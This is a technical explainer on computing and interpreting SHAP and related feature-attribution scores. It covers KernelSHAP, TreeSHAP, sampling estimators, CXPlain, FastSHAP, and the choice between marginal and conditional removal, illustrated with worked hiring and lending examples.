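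φ_i − φ_j = Σ over T of ω(T) × ( v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ),

where T runs over the sets that contain neither feature, and ω(T) is π(T ∪ {i}) divided by the sum of such weights. In other words, the difference between two scores is the average difference in output when one feature takes the other's place. Simplifying the fractions gives

ω(T) = |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!.

With four features, these weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. Subtracting one feature's Shapley formula from the other's gives the same weights. Since the fitted scores and the Shapley values have the same differences and the same total, they must be equal.

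Another practical advantage of the regression is that every run of the model helps to estimate all the scores. Pelegrina and colleagues point out that most of the calculation depends only on which sets the analyst chose. An analyst explaining many predictions can do that part once and then insert the model's outputs for each person.

An exact answer still requires evaluating every set, so KernelSHAP samples sets with probabilities proportional to their weights. The fit is exact for the full and empty sets but may be very poor for the sets in between, as one of the original experiments shows.

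### The original experiments

Lundberg and Lee tested whether SHAP agrees with people's own explanations of simple models. In one problem, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. In the other, three men answer five, four and zero quiz questions correctly, and they earn $5 because the best score is five. Thirty people divided the credit in the sickness problem and 52 in the quiz problem, all recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

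SHAP gives the fever and the cough 1 each, and gives the men $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee found that the participants' explanations agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. They published only the most common answer to each problem, so the results don't show how much the participants disagreed.

The task also favoured SHAP, because asking people to divide a total is close to asking for efficiency. If we fit LIME's linear model to all four combinations of symptoms, with the usual width (α² = 1.5 for two features) and no penalty, each symptom scores about −0.3. These scores are a strange way to divide a sickness score of 2, but their negative sign correctly indicates that curing one symptom would raise the sickness score, from 2 to 5. SHAP gives each symptom a score of 1, which suggests that curing one would lower it. The experiment is evidence about how people share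 out credit, but it provides little evidence about which scores best describe a model's behaviour.

Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with the older sampling method on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used only 3 of 100. For one feature of each tree, they repeated the estimate 200 times at each sample size. KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of model runs. They ran it with a lasso, a form of regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero, which should help most when a model uses few of its inputs.

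### TreeSHAP

For decision trees, one can calculate the scores without sampling sets of features. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features, and the results lead to a leaf containing a number. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes the scores for a sum of trees in time proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree, and D is the greatest depth. Because Shapley values are additive, TreeSHAP can score each tree separately and add the scores.

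The original version, called path-dependent, follows the person's actual answer at each question about a kept feature. At a question about a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each one. Doing this separately for every set of kept features would take exponential time, so the algorithm goes through the tree once and tracks the proportion of sets of each size that reach each leaf.

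The other version, interventional TreeSHAP, uses marginal removal. It compares the person with one background example at a time and averages the results. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains why this is fast. For the mixed input to reach a given leaf, certain features must keep the person's values and certain others must take the background example's values. If a features must stay and b must be replaced, the leaf contributes its value c to v(S) only when all of these conditions hold, just like an AND classifier. A feature that must stay then scores

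c × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!,

because this is the share of orders in which it arrives after all the others that must stay and before any that must be replaced. Each feature that must be replaced scores −c × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!. The algorithm only has to add up these terms over the leaves.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP was meant to estimate conditional removal, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes its approximation as imperfect. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to an implicit assumption that the features the tree splits on are independent of the others.

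In the hiring example, suppose one tree splits only on lifting ability, while another splits first on gender and then on lifting ability in both branches. Both compute f(L, G) = L, so they make identical decisions. For the man with high lifting ability, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives gender a score of 0 in the first tree and 0.2 in the second, because the second tree has a separate branch for men, where 90% of the training examples have high lifting ability. Interventional TreeSHAP gives gender a score of 0 in both. An auditor who used the path-dependent version could therefore reach different conclusions about two models that make the same decisions. By 2023 the SHAP software used the interventional version by default, but users can change this with a single setting, so a report of TreeSHAP scores should state which version produced them.

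### Why exact scores are hard to compute

No comparably fast algorithm is likely to exist for models in general. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) gives a short argument. Take a classifier M with n yes-or-no inputs, and let all 2^n combinations be equally likely. By efficiency, the scores for any input e add up to M(e) minus the average output. The average output is just the share of combinations that M accepts, so

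number of accepted combinations = 2^n × ( M(e) − sum of the scores ).

A fast algorithm for computing SHAP scores could therefore also be used to quickly count the combinations that satisfy a logical formula. This counting problem is #P-hard, and computer scientists widely believe no algorithm can solve such problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

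The difficulty in this argument comes from computing the model's average output, not from the many orders of features. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that, in general, when features are independent, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. This is intractable even for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in common use.

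SHAP scores can be computed quickly for some models. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) proves this for logical circuits in which the inputs to any AND gate share no variables and no two inputs to any OR gate can be true at once. If either condition is dropped, the problem becomes #P-hard again.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends the hardness results to neural networks and to classifiers made of many trees, such as random forests. The results cover conditional removal, marginal removal and replacement with a single fixed input. They are compatible with TreeSHAP because TreeSHAP explains the sum of the trees' outputs. If the model turns that sum into a yes-or-no decision, additivity no longer applies, so one can't treat the trees separately.

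Random sampling avoids the problem by accepting a small absolute error. But *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) notes that estimating the scores to within a fixed percentage of their true size is NP-hard, so it probably can't be done in polynomial time either. An absolute error of 0.01 hardly matters for a score of 0.3 but may reverse the sign of a score of 0.005.

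### Reducing the sampling error

KernelSHAP usually tests only some of the sets and estimates each v(S) from a limited number of background examples, and both introduce sampling error into its scores. More runs of the model can reduce both errors, but researchers have also found ways to get more accurate scores from the same number of runs.

The SHAP software uses two such improvements. It avoids drawing the same set repeatedly, which helps when the number of samples approaches 2^d. It also uses paired sampling, drawing each set together with its complement. In Musco and Witter's experiments, paired sampling alone reduced the error of their own method by a factor of about four or more.

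Their method, Leverage SHAP, also changes how often each set is sampled. A row's leverage score measures how much the row can affect a regression, and sampling rows in proportion to these scores is known to give nearly optimal fits. Musco and Witter proved that a set S has a leverage score of 1/C(d, |S|) in KernelSHAP's regression. Leverage SHAP therefore picks a size from 1 to d − 1 at random, then a random set of that size. With 100 features, sets of 1 or 99 features make up about 20% of the samples in KernelSHAP's basic scheme and about 2% in Leverage SHAP.

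For a fixed accuracy in the regression, the number of model runs Leverage SHAP needs grows in proportion to d log d, which is only slightly faster than the number of features, d. The error in the scores also depends on how well a linear model fits v, so strong interactions between features still require more runs. On the "adult" income data, with ten runs per feature, the average squared error relative to the size of the true scores was 0.060 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.010 for the SHAP software's version and 0.004 for Leverage SHAP. Over eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the software's version.

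Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why paired sampling works so well. Any value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

odd part = ½ ( v(S) − v(D∖S) ),  even part = ½ ( v(S) + v(D∖S) ).

The even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value. This gives another proof that QII and SHAP agree, since v and its dual have the same odd part. When an analyst measures both v(S) and v(D∖S), the regression can separate the two parts, so the even part no longer affects the estimates.

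The same idea explains a result proved in *PolySHAP* (2026), which adds interactions between features to KernelSHAP's linear model. With paired sampling, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same scores as a model that includes every interaction between two features, without having to fit those interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues generalise this, showing that under paired sampling, extending the model from interactions of an odd size to the next even size never changes the scores.

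Their estimator, OddSHAP, therefore fits only interactions among odd numbers of features. There are far too many of these to include them all, so it first fits decision trees to the sampled outputs and uses them to pick the largest interactions. The table compares OddSHAP with three other methods, using roughly 100 model runs per feature. Permutation sampling averages over random orders of the features, and RegressionMSR fits decision trees to the outputs and then corrects for the trees' errors.

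| Model explained | Features | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 14 | 62 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Image classifier | 16 | 12 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Trees, cancer data | 30 | 11 | 3.2 | 30 | 0.42 |
| Trees, health survey | 79 | 350 | 62 | 24 | 5.8 |

*Mean squared error of the scores, in units of 0.00001. Errors are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the models' outputs have different scales.*

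OddSHAP is by far the most accurate of these four methods on the tree models, but RegressionMSR does slightly better on the two neural networks. With 10,000 runs, OddSHAP's error was between 6 and 62 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's on the models in that comparison. OddSHAP needs more computation to reach this accuracy, because the time for its regression grows with the cube of the number of runs. This matters less when the model is slow, because running the model then takes most of the time.

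Another estimator in the same comparison assumes there are no interactions among five or more features. It beat OddSHAP on most of the tree models but did much worse on the neural networks, where Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that interactions among that many features are substantial.

All these estimators repeat their computation for each new prediction. A user who needs explanations for thousands of people can instead train an amortised explainer, such as FastSHAP, which learns from many predictions and then outputs a new person's scores in one pass.

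## Can a second model be trained to produce the scores, as CXPlain does?

Amortised explainers differ in the scores they learn to output. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) trains an explainer to predict how much the original model's error rises when one feature is missing.

CXPlain's training objective comes from an earlier neural network that learned to make predictions and score its own inputs at the same time. In that earlier work, the objective required a particular architecture. CXPlain keeps the explainer separate from the model being explained, so it can explain any existing model without retraining that model.

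### How CXPlain works

The analyst needs the model, N examples with their true labels, and a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the true label. CXPlain processes each example in four steps:

1. Run the model on the example and compute its loss.
2. Mask one feature, for instance by setting it to zero, and compute the loss again. Do this for each feature in turn.
3. Subtract the original loss from each new one. The result, Δ_i, is the rise in loss from masking feature i.
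4. Divide each rise by the sum of all the rises, so that the target scores ω_i = Δ_i / Σ_j Δ_j add up to 1.

Apart from the loss and the division, this is occlusion.

Suppose a lender's model gives a borrower a 0.9 probability of repaying, and she does repay. A common loss function is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The target scores could then look like this:

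| Feature masked | Predicted probability of repayment | Rise in loss | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.775 |
| Age | 0.8 | 0.118 | 0.225 |
| ZIP code | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The explainer, usually a neural network, receives only the borrower's features and outputs its own scores, â₁ to â_d. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the targets and these scores, averaged over the N examples. For one example it is

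Σ over i of ω_i ln(ω_i / â_i),

which is zero only when the two sets of scores match. If the explainer gave this borrower's features 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence would be about 0.27.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *CXPlain* (2019), one reviewer asked why anyone would train an explainer instead of reporting the target scores. One reason is that computing the target scores requires true labels, which a trained explainer doesn't need. A lender explaining a decision today, for example, doesn't yet know whether the applicant will repay. Schwab and Karlen agree that an analyst can use the target scores directly when labels are available, as they often are during development.

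Working without labels also limits the explainer. Two borrowers with the same features may have different targets if only one repays, but the explainer must give both the same scores. Minimising the KL divergence leads it to output the average of the two targets, which may not be accurate for either borrower.

Computing the targets for N examples with d features each takes N(d + 1) runs of the model, because each example needs one run with nothing masked and one run for each masked feature. For images, Schwab and Karlen recommend masking blocks of adjacent pixels, because a single pixel rarely affects the output much and masking blocks takes fewer runs. A training log left in their published PDF lists 11,982 images of digits and an explainer with 196 outputs, which matches one score for every 2 × 2 block of a 28 × 28 image. If they masked one such block at a time, the targets took about 2.4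 million runs.

Schwab and Karlen expect the explainer to make up for this computation quickly, but that depends on the method it is compared with. Compared with a method that needs 1,000 runs per prediction, the explainer would save runs after about 2,400 predictions. Occlusion needs only d + 1 runs per prediction, and it doesn't need labels if the analyst measures the change in the output instead of the loss. Compared with occlusion, the explainer would save runs only after N predictions, the same number it was trained on.

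### Why Schwab and Karlen call the scores causal

CXPlain is short for "causal explanations", and its definition of causality comes from the economist Clive Granger. In 1969 he proposed that X causes Y if leaving X out of all the available information makes Y harder to predict. This definition assumes that the available information includes every relevant variable and that causes come before their effects. The first assumption fails if, for example, the data include barometer readings but not air pressure itself. Leaving out the readings would then make storms harder to predict, so the barometer would wrongly count as a cause of storms.

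Observational data generally can't show whether these assumptions hold. Schwab and Karlen argue that they always hold for a model's own inputs. The model computes its output from its inputs, so the inputs come first, and on deterministic hardware and software nothing else affects the output.

This is a good argument about the model's output, but CXPlain measures the model's error. The error also depends on the true label, and a model's inputs rarely include everything that affects the label. Suppose a model predicts a house price of $400,000 with all its features and $600,000 with one of them masked. If the house sold for $500,000, the error is $100,000 both times, so the feature scores zero even though masking it changed the prediction by $200,000. A NeurIPS reviewer raised a similar problem with classifiers, pointing out that a feature that switches the prediction from one wrong class to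 another may get no credit, although a developer looking for bugs would want to know about it.

The target scores have a causal basis that doesn't depend on Granger's definition. Masking is an intervention on the model's input, so any change in the loss is an effect of that particular replacement. Schwab and Karlen told the reviewers that they were not trying to estimate what would happen if a feature's value changed, even though masking shows this for one new value.

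Two reviewers thought the word "causal" would mislead readers. One had expected Pearl's theory of interventions and was disappointed to find, deep in the paper, that it used Granger causality. The other raised the paper's score from 4 to 5 after reading the reply, but still worried that most readers would think the paper was about interventions.

Schwab and Karlen limit the claim only near the end of the published paper, where they write that the associations CXPlain reports "do not in any way indicate that there is a causal relationship" between the corresponding variables outside the model. A high score for income, for example, doesn't show that a pay rise would help the borrower repay.

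Once the explainer is in use, even the link to the masking experiment is indirect. CXPlain uses data from earlier borrowers to predict what masking would have shown for a new one, without masking anything or running the lender's model.

### Redundant and harmful features

CXPlain has the same difficulty with redundant features as occlusion, and dividing each rise in loss by the sum of the rises makes it worse. For the model x₁ OR x₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a true label of 1, replacing either input with 0 leaves the loss unchanged, so each target score is 0/0, which is undefined.

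The Shapley value has no such difficulty. If removed features become zero, then v(∅) = 0 and v(S) = 1 for every other set, so each feature scores 1/2. (Štrumbelj and Kononenko's score of 1/8 for the same function came from random replacements, which often produce an output of 1 by themselves.)

A program needs a rule for the undefined case, such as replacing every rise of zero with the same tiny positive number. Each feature in the OR example would then score 1/2, which matches the Shapley value only by coincidence. If the model had a third feature that it never used, all three would score 1/3, although the unused feature's Shapley value would be zero.

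Features that are almost redundant cause a less obvious problem. Suppose a model gives the correct class these probabilities:

| Features present | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.99 |
| x₁ only | 0.98 |
| x₂ only | 0.989 |
| Neither | 0.01 |

Masking x₁ raises the loss by 0.001, and masking x₂ raises it by 0.010. Dividing each increase by their sum gives scores of 0.09 and 0.91, so a difference of less than one percentage point in the output becomes a tenfold difference between the scores. The Shapley values of the probability are both about 0.49.

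One reviewer strongly objected to masking features one at a time, saying it was essentially equivalent to assuming that their contributions add up, which is very unlikely for a deep network. The reviewer accepted that this saves computation but thought the paper should call it an extreme approximation. Masking whole blocks of pixels helps with redundancy inside a block, but two blocks can still be redundant with each other.

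The formula can also give positive scores to features that make the prediction worse. Suppose the borrower with a 0.9 chance of repaying had defaulted. Masking her income would have improved the prediction by raising the predicted probability of default from 0.1 to 0.4. The loss changes are −1.39 for income and −0.69 for age. Their sum is also negative, so dividing each change by it gives positive scores of 2/3 for income and 1/3 for age.

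If some changes are positive and others negative, the targets can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and the KL divergence no longer makes sense. Setting negative changes to zero would hide the harmful features, and taking absolute values would make them look the same as helpful ones.

The scores also depend on the replacement value. The documentation for the *CXPlain* software says zero is typically a sensible default for tables and images, but the paper recommends it only if zero has no special meaning. In the hiring example, zero means low lifting ability in one feature and a woman in the other. If the applicant is a woman with low lifting ability, masking with zeros changes nothing, so both of her scores are undefined, even though lifting ability alone determines the output. Replacing her lifting ability with the average, 0.5, would change the output.

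The reviewer who disliked one-by-one masking also asked why an average, or even worse a zero, should be a meaningful replacement. The reviewer named two papers that use a distribution of values instead. The published version cites both, and Schwab and Karlen accept that such methods could be more principled than using a single value.

### Intervals from several explainers

A single explainer doesn't show which of its scores are unreliable. Schwab and Karlen therefore train several by bootstrap resampling. They draw N examples at random, with replacement, from the N training examples, train an explainer on them, and repeat this M times. They report the median of the M scores for each feature, along with a confidence interval. A 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile of the scores to the 95% quantile. All M explainers can use the same target scores, so a larger ensemble needs more training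 but no extra runs of the original model.

To test the intervals, Schwab and Karlen ranked the pixels of 100 unseen digits by the measured effect of masking them, and compared this ranking with the explainer's. They used only the top 2.5% of pixels, about 20 per image. Pixels with wider intervals tended to have larger errors in rank. This correlation was significantly stronger than for randomly chosen intervals, even with a small ensemble, and adding more explainers strengthened it.

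This suggests that the width of an interval can help a user decide which scores to distrust. It doesn't show that a 90% interval contains the correct score 90% of the time, because the test measured only the correlation. The intervals also can't reveal a flaw in the targets. If masking consistently gives misleading targets for a pair of redundant features, all the explainers will learn the same mistake and agree closely, so the interval will be narrow.

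### Tests on digits and photographs

Schwab and Karlen compared several explanation methods on two image classifiers they had trained. One classifier distinguished handwritten 8s from 3s in MNIST, a standard collection of digits, with 99.85% accuracy. Good scores for an 8 should pick out the strokes that distinguish it from a 3. The other classifier distinguished gorillas from zebras in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with 96.73% accuracy. For 100 test images from each collection, they masked the pixels that each method ranked highest (the top 10% in the digits and the top 30% in the photographs) and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell.

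They measured confidence in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can still change a lot when p is close to 0 or 1. For example, when p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the log odds fall by 4.6.

Schwab and Karlen found that CXPlain was competitive on the digits with the best other method, DeepSHAP, which is a fast version of SHAP for neural networks. On the photographs, CXPlain did significantly better than the best competitor, LIME. On the digits, an explainer built as a U-net, a network designed to mark out regions of an image, produced significantly better scores than one built as a plain neural network.

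CXPlain probably had an advantage in this test, as a reviewer pointed out. Its explainer learns which parts of an image increase the loss when masked, and the test masks parts of an image and measures how much the model's confidence falls. For a correctly classified image these are nearly the same quantity, whereas LIME and SHAP were designed to estimate something else. Schwab and Karlen borrowed the test from the developers of DeepLIFT rather than designing it to suit their own method, but that doesn't remove the advantage. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer nevertheless judged the paper solid and well supported, and wrote that the reviewers found Schwab and Karlen's reply compelling.

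Schwab and Karlen also thought that CXPlain's explanations looked better. In one photograph, SHAP and LIME gave substantial scores to the wall behind a gorilla, while CXPlain concentrated almost entirely on the animal. This is weak evidence, since a classifier may use the wall, and an explanation that ignored it would then look sensible but be wrong.

The speed results are clearer. CXPlain explained images much faster than LIME and SHAP, and about as fast as the gradient-based methods. Its advantage over LIME and SHAP was larger for the photographs, because those two methods run the classifier many times and each run takes longer on a large image. These times do not include training the explainer.

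### Training an explainer on Shapley values

A second model can also learn to predict Shapley values, which handle redundant features better. Computing exact Shapley values for thousands of training examples would usually take far too long, so FastSHAP trains a neural network directly on KernelSHAP's regression problem instead.

KernelSHAP solves that problem for one person at a time. FastSHAP instead adjusts the weights of a network whose outputs, φ₁(x) to φ_d(x), are the scores for any person x. During training it repeatedly picks a person and a random set of features S, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel, and changes the network to reduce

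( v_x(S) − v_x(∅) − Σ over i in S of φ_i(x) )²,

where v_x is the value function for person x. FastSHAP can also correct the total. If the scores don't add up to v_x(D) − v_x(∅), it divides the difference equally among the features.

For any one person, the scores that minimise this error on average are the Shapley values, for the same reason as in KernelSHAP. A network flexible enough to fit everyone would therefore learn everyone's Shapley values without being given any as targets. Training doesn't require true labels either, because v_x depends only on the model's output.

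In the OR example, the only sets to sample are {x₁} and {x₂}, and both have a value of 1. Suppose the network outputs 0.5 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. The total should be 1, so FastSHAP adds 0.2 to each and gets 0.7 and 0.3. The average squared error is then ½ × (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.29. Scores of 1/2 each reduce it to 0.25, the lowest possible value. The error can't reach zero because no additive explanation fits OR exactly. So a large training error doesn't necessarily indicate bad scores, because the model may have strong interactions.

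An explainer can also learn from rough estimates of the Shapley values. The simplest estimate uses one random order of the features. For OR, this gives all the credit to whichever feature comes first, so the targets are 1 and 0 half the time and 0 and 1 the other half. Each target is wrong, but their average is correct. If t is a noisy target whose average is the true score φ, an explainer that outputs a has an expected squared error of

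E(t − a)² = (φ − a)² + Var(t).

The noise adds Var(t), which doesn't depend on a, so the best output is still φ. With enough training examples, the errors in the individual targets cancel out. More examples wouldn't solve CXPlain's problem with OR, because masking either input gives a rise of zero every time.

Training a model to predict Shapley values still requires choosing how to fill in the removed features. In the hiring example, an explainer trained with marginal removal and one trained with conditional removal would give gender different scores, however accurate both were.

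Any amortised explainer can also be wrong about a particular person. Correcting the total doesn't prevent this, since scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for the OR example also add up to 1. One of CXPlain's reviewers expected people to want explanations mostly for outliers and failures, for which there are likely to be few similar training examples. Occasional errors may not matter much to a company summarising a million predictions. But for someone contesting a single loan decision, running KernelSHAP on her application is safer, and a slow method is practical when there is only one prediction to explain.

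## What should stand in for a removed feature?

Running KernelSHAP on a single loan application still leaves the analyst with a choice about which values the model receives in place of the removed features. Let x_S be the person's values for the kept features, S, and let R be the removed features. The usual options are:

- **Fixed baseline:** v(S) = f(x_S, b_R), where b is a single reference input, such as an all-black image or an average applicant.
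- **Marginal removal:** v(S) = E( f(x_S, X_R) ), where X_R comes from a random person in the whole dataset.
- **Conditional removal:** v(S) = E( f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ), where X_R comes only from people who share the kept values.

Marginal removal amounts to using every person in the dataset as a baseline and averaging the results. Sundararajan and Najmi prove in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) that marginal removal gives the same scores as conditional removal when the features are independent. The scores differ when features are correlated, as they are in most real datasets.

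"Interventional" Shapley values usually mean marginal removal, because the analyst intervenes on the model's inputs. The name can mislead, since these values don't show what would happen if someone intervened on the features in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses "causal" for a further option, which draws the removed features from the distribution that would follow such an intervention. Conditional removal is also called "observational" or "on-manifold".

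### The hiring example in full

The hiring model uses only lifting ability, f(L, G) = L, and nine men in ten have high lifting ability. For a man with high lifting ability, the value functions are:

| Features kept | v(S), marginal removal | v(S), conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gender | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Lifting ability | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when gender is the one feature kept, because conditional removal then samples the applicant's lifting ability from other men instead of from all applicants.

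Under marginal removal, lifting ability adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and gender adds nothing, so their scores are 0.5 and 0. Under conditional removal, lifting ability adds 0.5 if it comes first but only 0.1 if it comes after gender, so its score is the average, 0.30. Gender adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.20.

The model doesn't use gender, so the 0.20 reflects what his gender indicates about his lifting ability. For a man with low lifting ability, whom the model rejects, conditional removal gives lifting ability −0.7 and gender +0.2. The model would give a woman with the same lifting ability the same output, but he might conclude from the +0.2 that it favours men and that she would have done worse.

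With a fixed baseline, the scores for a man with high lifting ability depend on whom we compare him with. If we compare him with a woman who has low lifting ability, lifting ability scores 1 and gender scores 0. If we compare him with a woman who also has high lifting ability, both features score 0, because the model gives them the same output.

### The argument for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues regard scores like the 0.20 for gender as a conceptual mistake. Because the model's inputs are only copies of a person's features, typing "man" into the gender field doesn't change what the lifting field contains, and the other inputs keep their ordinary distribution:

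E( f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ) = E( f(x_S, X_R) ).

The right-hand side is marginal removal. Lundberg and Lee used it only to approximate the conditional average, but Janzing and colleagues think it is the right quantity to compute. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

An unused feature can have a non-zero score even though the Shapley value gives dummies zero, because the dummy condition applies to the value function v, not to the model f. In the hiring example, under conditional removal, adding gender to the empty set raises v from 0.5 to 0.9, so gender is not a dummy in v even though f ignores it.

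This argument seems right for the question of which inputs cause the model's output, but the experiments add little to it. Janzing and colleagues explained linear models of simulated data and of smartphone motion data, taking α_i (x_i − E(X_i)) as the correct score for feature i, where α_i is the feature's coefficient. Marginal removal came closer to these scores than conditional removal did. But for a linear model this formula is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so conditional removal could not have done better.

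### One theorem, several Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi object to justifying SHAP by Shapley's uniqueness theorem, because the theorem does not specify the value function. Even small differences in how replacement values are drawn can change the scores, including when both procedures ignore the kept features. Suppose two yes-or-no features are always equal, each is 1 half the time, and the model multiplies them. If both replacement values come from the same random person, the average output is 1/2. If each comes from a different person, it is 1/4. The model outputs 1 for an input of (1, 1), so the scores add up to 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

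Sundararajan and Najmi then ask which properties hold for the model itself. One is that if a model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature shouldn't lower its score. Conditional removal can violate this. Take f = 100x + y, with three equally likely inputs: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The score for y is about +16 at (1, 0) and −8 at (1, 1). Someone reading these scores would think raising y lowers the output, when it raises it. The reversal occurs because y = 0 only appears with x = 1, so a low y indicates a high x.

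They found the dummy problem in real data too. Their linear model of disease progression in 442 diabetes patients used only three of ten features, but conditional removal also gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

They also object that conditional removal violates additivity, because the scores for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the models' scores. This objection is weaker, because their example scores each model on only the feature it uses but scores the sum on both features. If both features are included in all three cases, the scores add up.

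Conditional scores depend on which features the analyst includes. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people with a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the features being scored, it received credit and the credit for the other features fell, even though the model had not changed and did not use body mass index.

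Sundararajan and Najmi favour a fixed baseline. Once someone has chosen the baseline, the Shapley value is the only method that meets their conditions, which include giving the same scores whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. They also see the choice of baseline as useful. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could share her age and differ from her only in things she can change, such as whether she has a high school diploma. Features on which she and the baseline agree always score zero, so the explanation covers only what she can act on. But age would score zero even if the lender's model had rejected her for her age, so this baseline would be a bad choice for an auditor.

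### The argument for conditional removal

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) want v(S) to resemble the model's output when one knows only the features in S. Of all guesses based on those features, the conditional average of the output has the smallest expected squared error. Someone who knew only that an applicant was a man should guess that the hiring model's output is 0.9, not 0.5.

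They extended KernelSHAP to estimate this average, for instance by giving more weight to people in the dataset who resemble the person on the kept features. They warn that assuming the features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. But "wrong" here means far from the conditional Shapley values, so the warning is circular in the same way as the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, except that it favors the conditional average.

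Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, raise a more serious problem for marginal removal. Marginal removal combines one person's kept values with another's replacement values, and the result may be off-distribution, meaning a combination that rarely or never occurs in the data. If the features are pixels, for example, a mixture of two handwritten digits may not look like any digit. The model has had little or no training on such inputs, so its outputs for them may not be sensible. The attribution scores can therefore be misleading even if the model behaves well on every real case.

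To test this, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In a normal point, every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden bit, so the values were all near 0 or all near 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were near the opposite value. They trained an outlier detector that classified every point correctly, and counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features had the five highest scores. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong with very little noise and two-thirds at the highest noise level. The error rate with conditional removal was far lower at every noise level.

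The errors arose because mixing points near 0 with points near 1 creates new outliers. This test is better than those on linear models because neither value function supplies the correct answer. But it still favours conditional removal in two ways. An outlier detector is meant to react to unusual combinations, so mixed inputs probably distort its scores more than they would an ordinary classifier's. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact distribution of their synthetic data, an advantage that an analyst with real data does not have.

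### Models that agree on all the data

Suppose lifting ability and gender were always equal in the hiring data. A model that used only lifting ability and one that used only gender would make the same decision about every applicant. For the man with high lifting ability, marginal removal would give lifting ability a score of 0.5 and gender a score of 0 under the first model, and the reverse under the second. Conditional removal would give each feature 0.25 under both models.

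Frye and colleagues count this as an advantage of conditional removal, because the two models behave identically on the data. They trained a neural network to predict income from census data, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one in 98.5% of cases. Averaged over the dataset, its marginal score for sex was zero, while its conditional scores were similar to those of the original network. They conclude that marginal removal can hide a model's bias.

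Both results can be correct. The marginal score measures the network's response to the sex input, and the new network no longer responds to it. Its predictions still differ between men and women in nearly the same way as before, because other inputs carry the same information. The marginal score is therefore the relevant one for a regulator who wants to know whether the network uses the sex field. The conditional score is more useful for finding out whether sex is informative about the predictions. But in the hypothetical hiring data, conditional removal could not distinguish a company that selects for strength from one that selects for being male, a difference that could decide a discrimination case.

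Conditional scores come closer to describing the data as the model becomes more accurate. If f(x) equals the true probability of the outcome, then v(S) is the probability of the outcome given only the features in S. Frye and colleagues checked this with a survey of drug use, using ten yes-or-no features to predict whether people had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten features.

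### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the analyst's goal. They recommend marginal removal, which they call "true to the model", for understanding a particular model. If the analyst is studying the process that produced the data and the model is only a tool, they recommend conditional removal, which they call "true to the data".

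In a linear model, correlation between features affects the scores from conditional removal but not those from marginal removal. Suppose f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1). Marginal removal gives scores of 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. If only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with correlation ρ, conditional removal gives 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, the scores for x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5, because the value of either feature then nearly determines the other.

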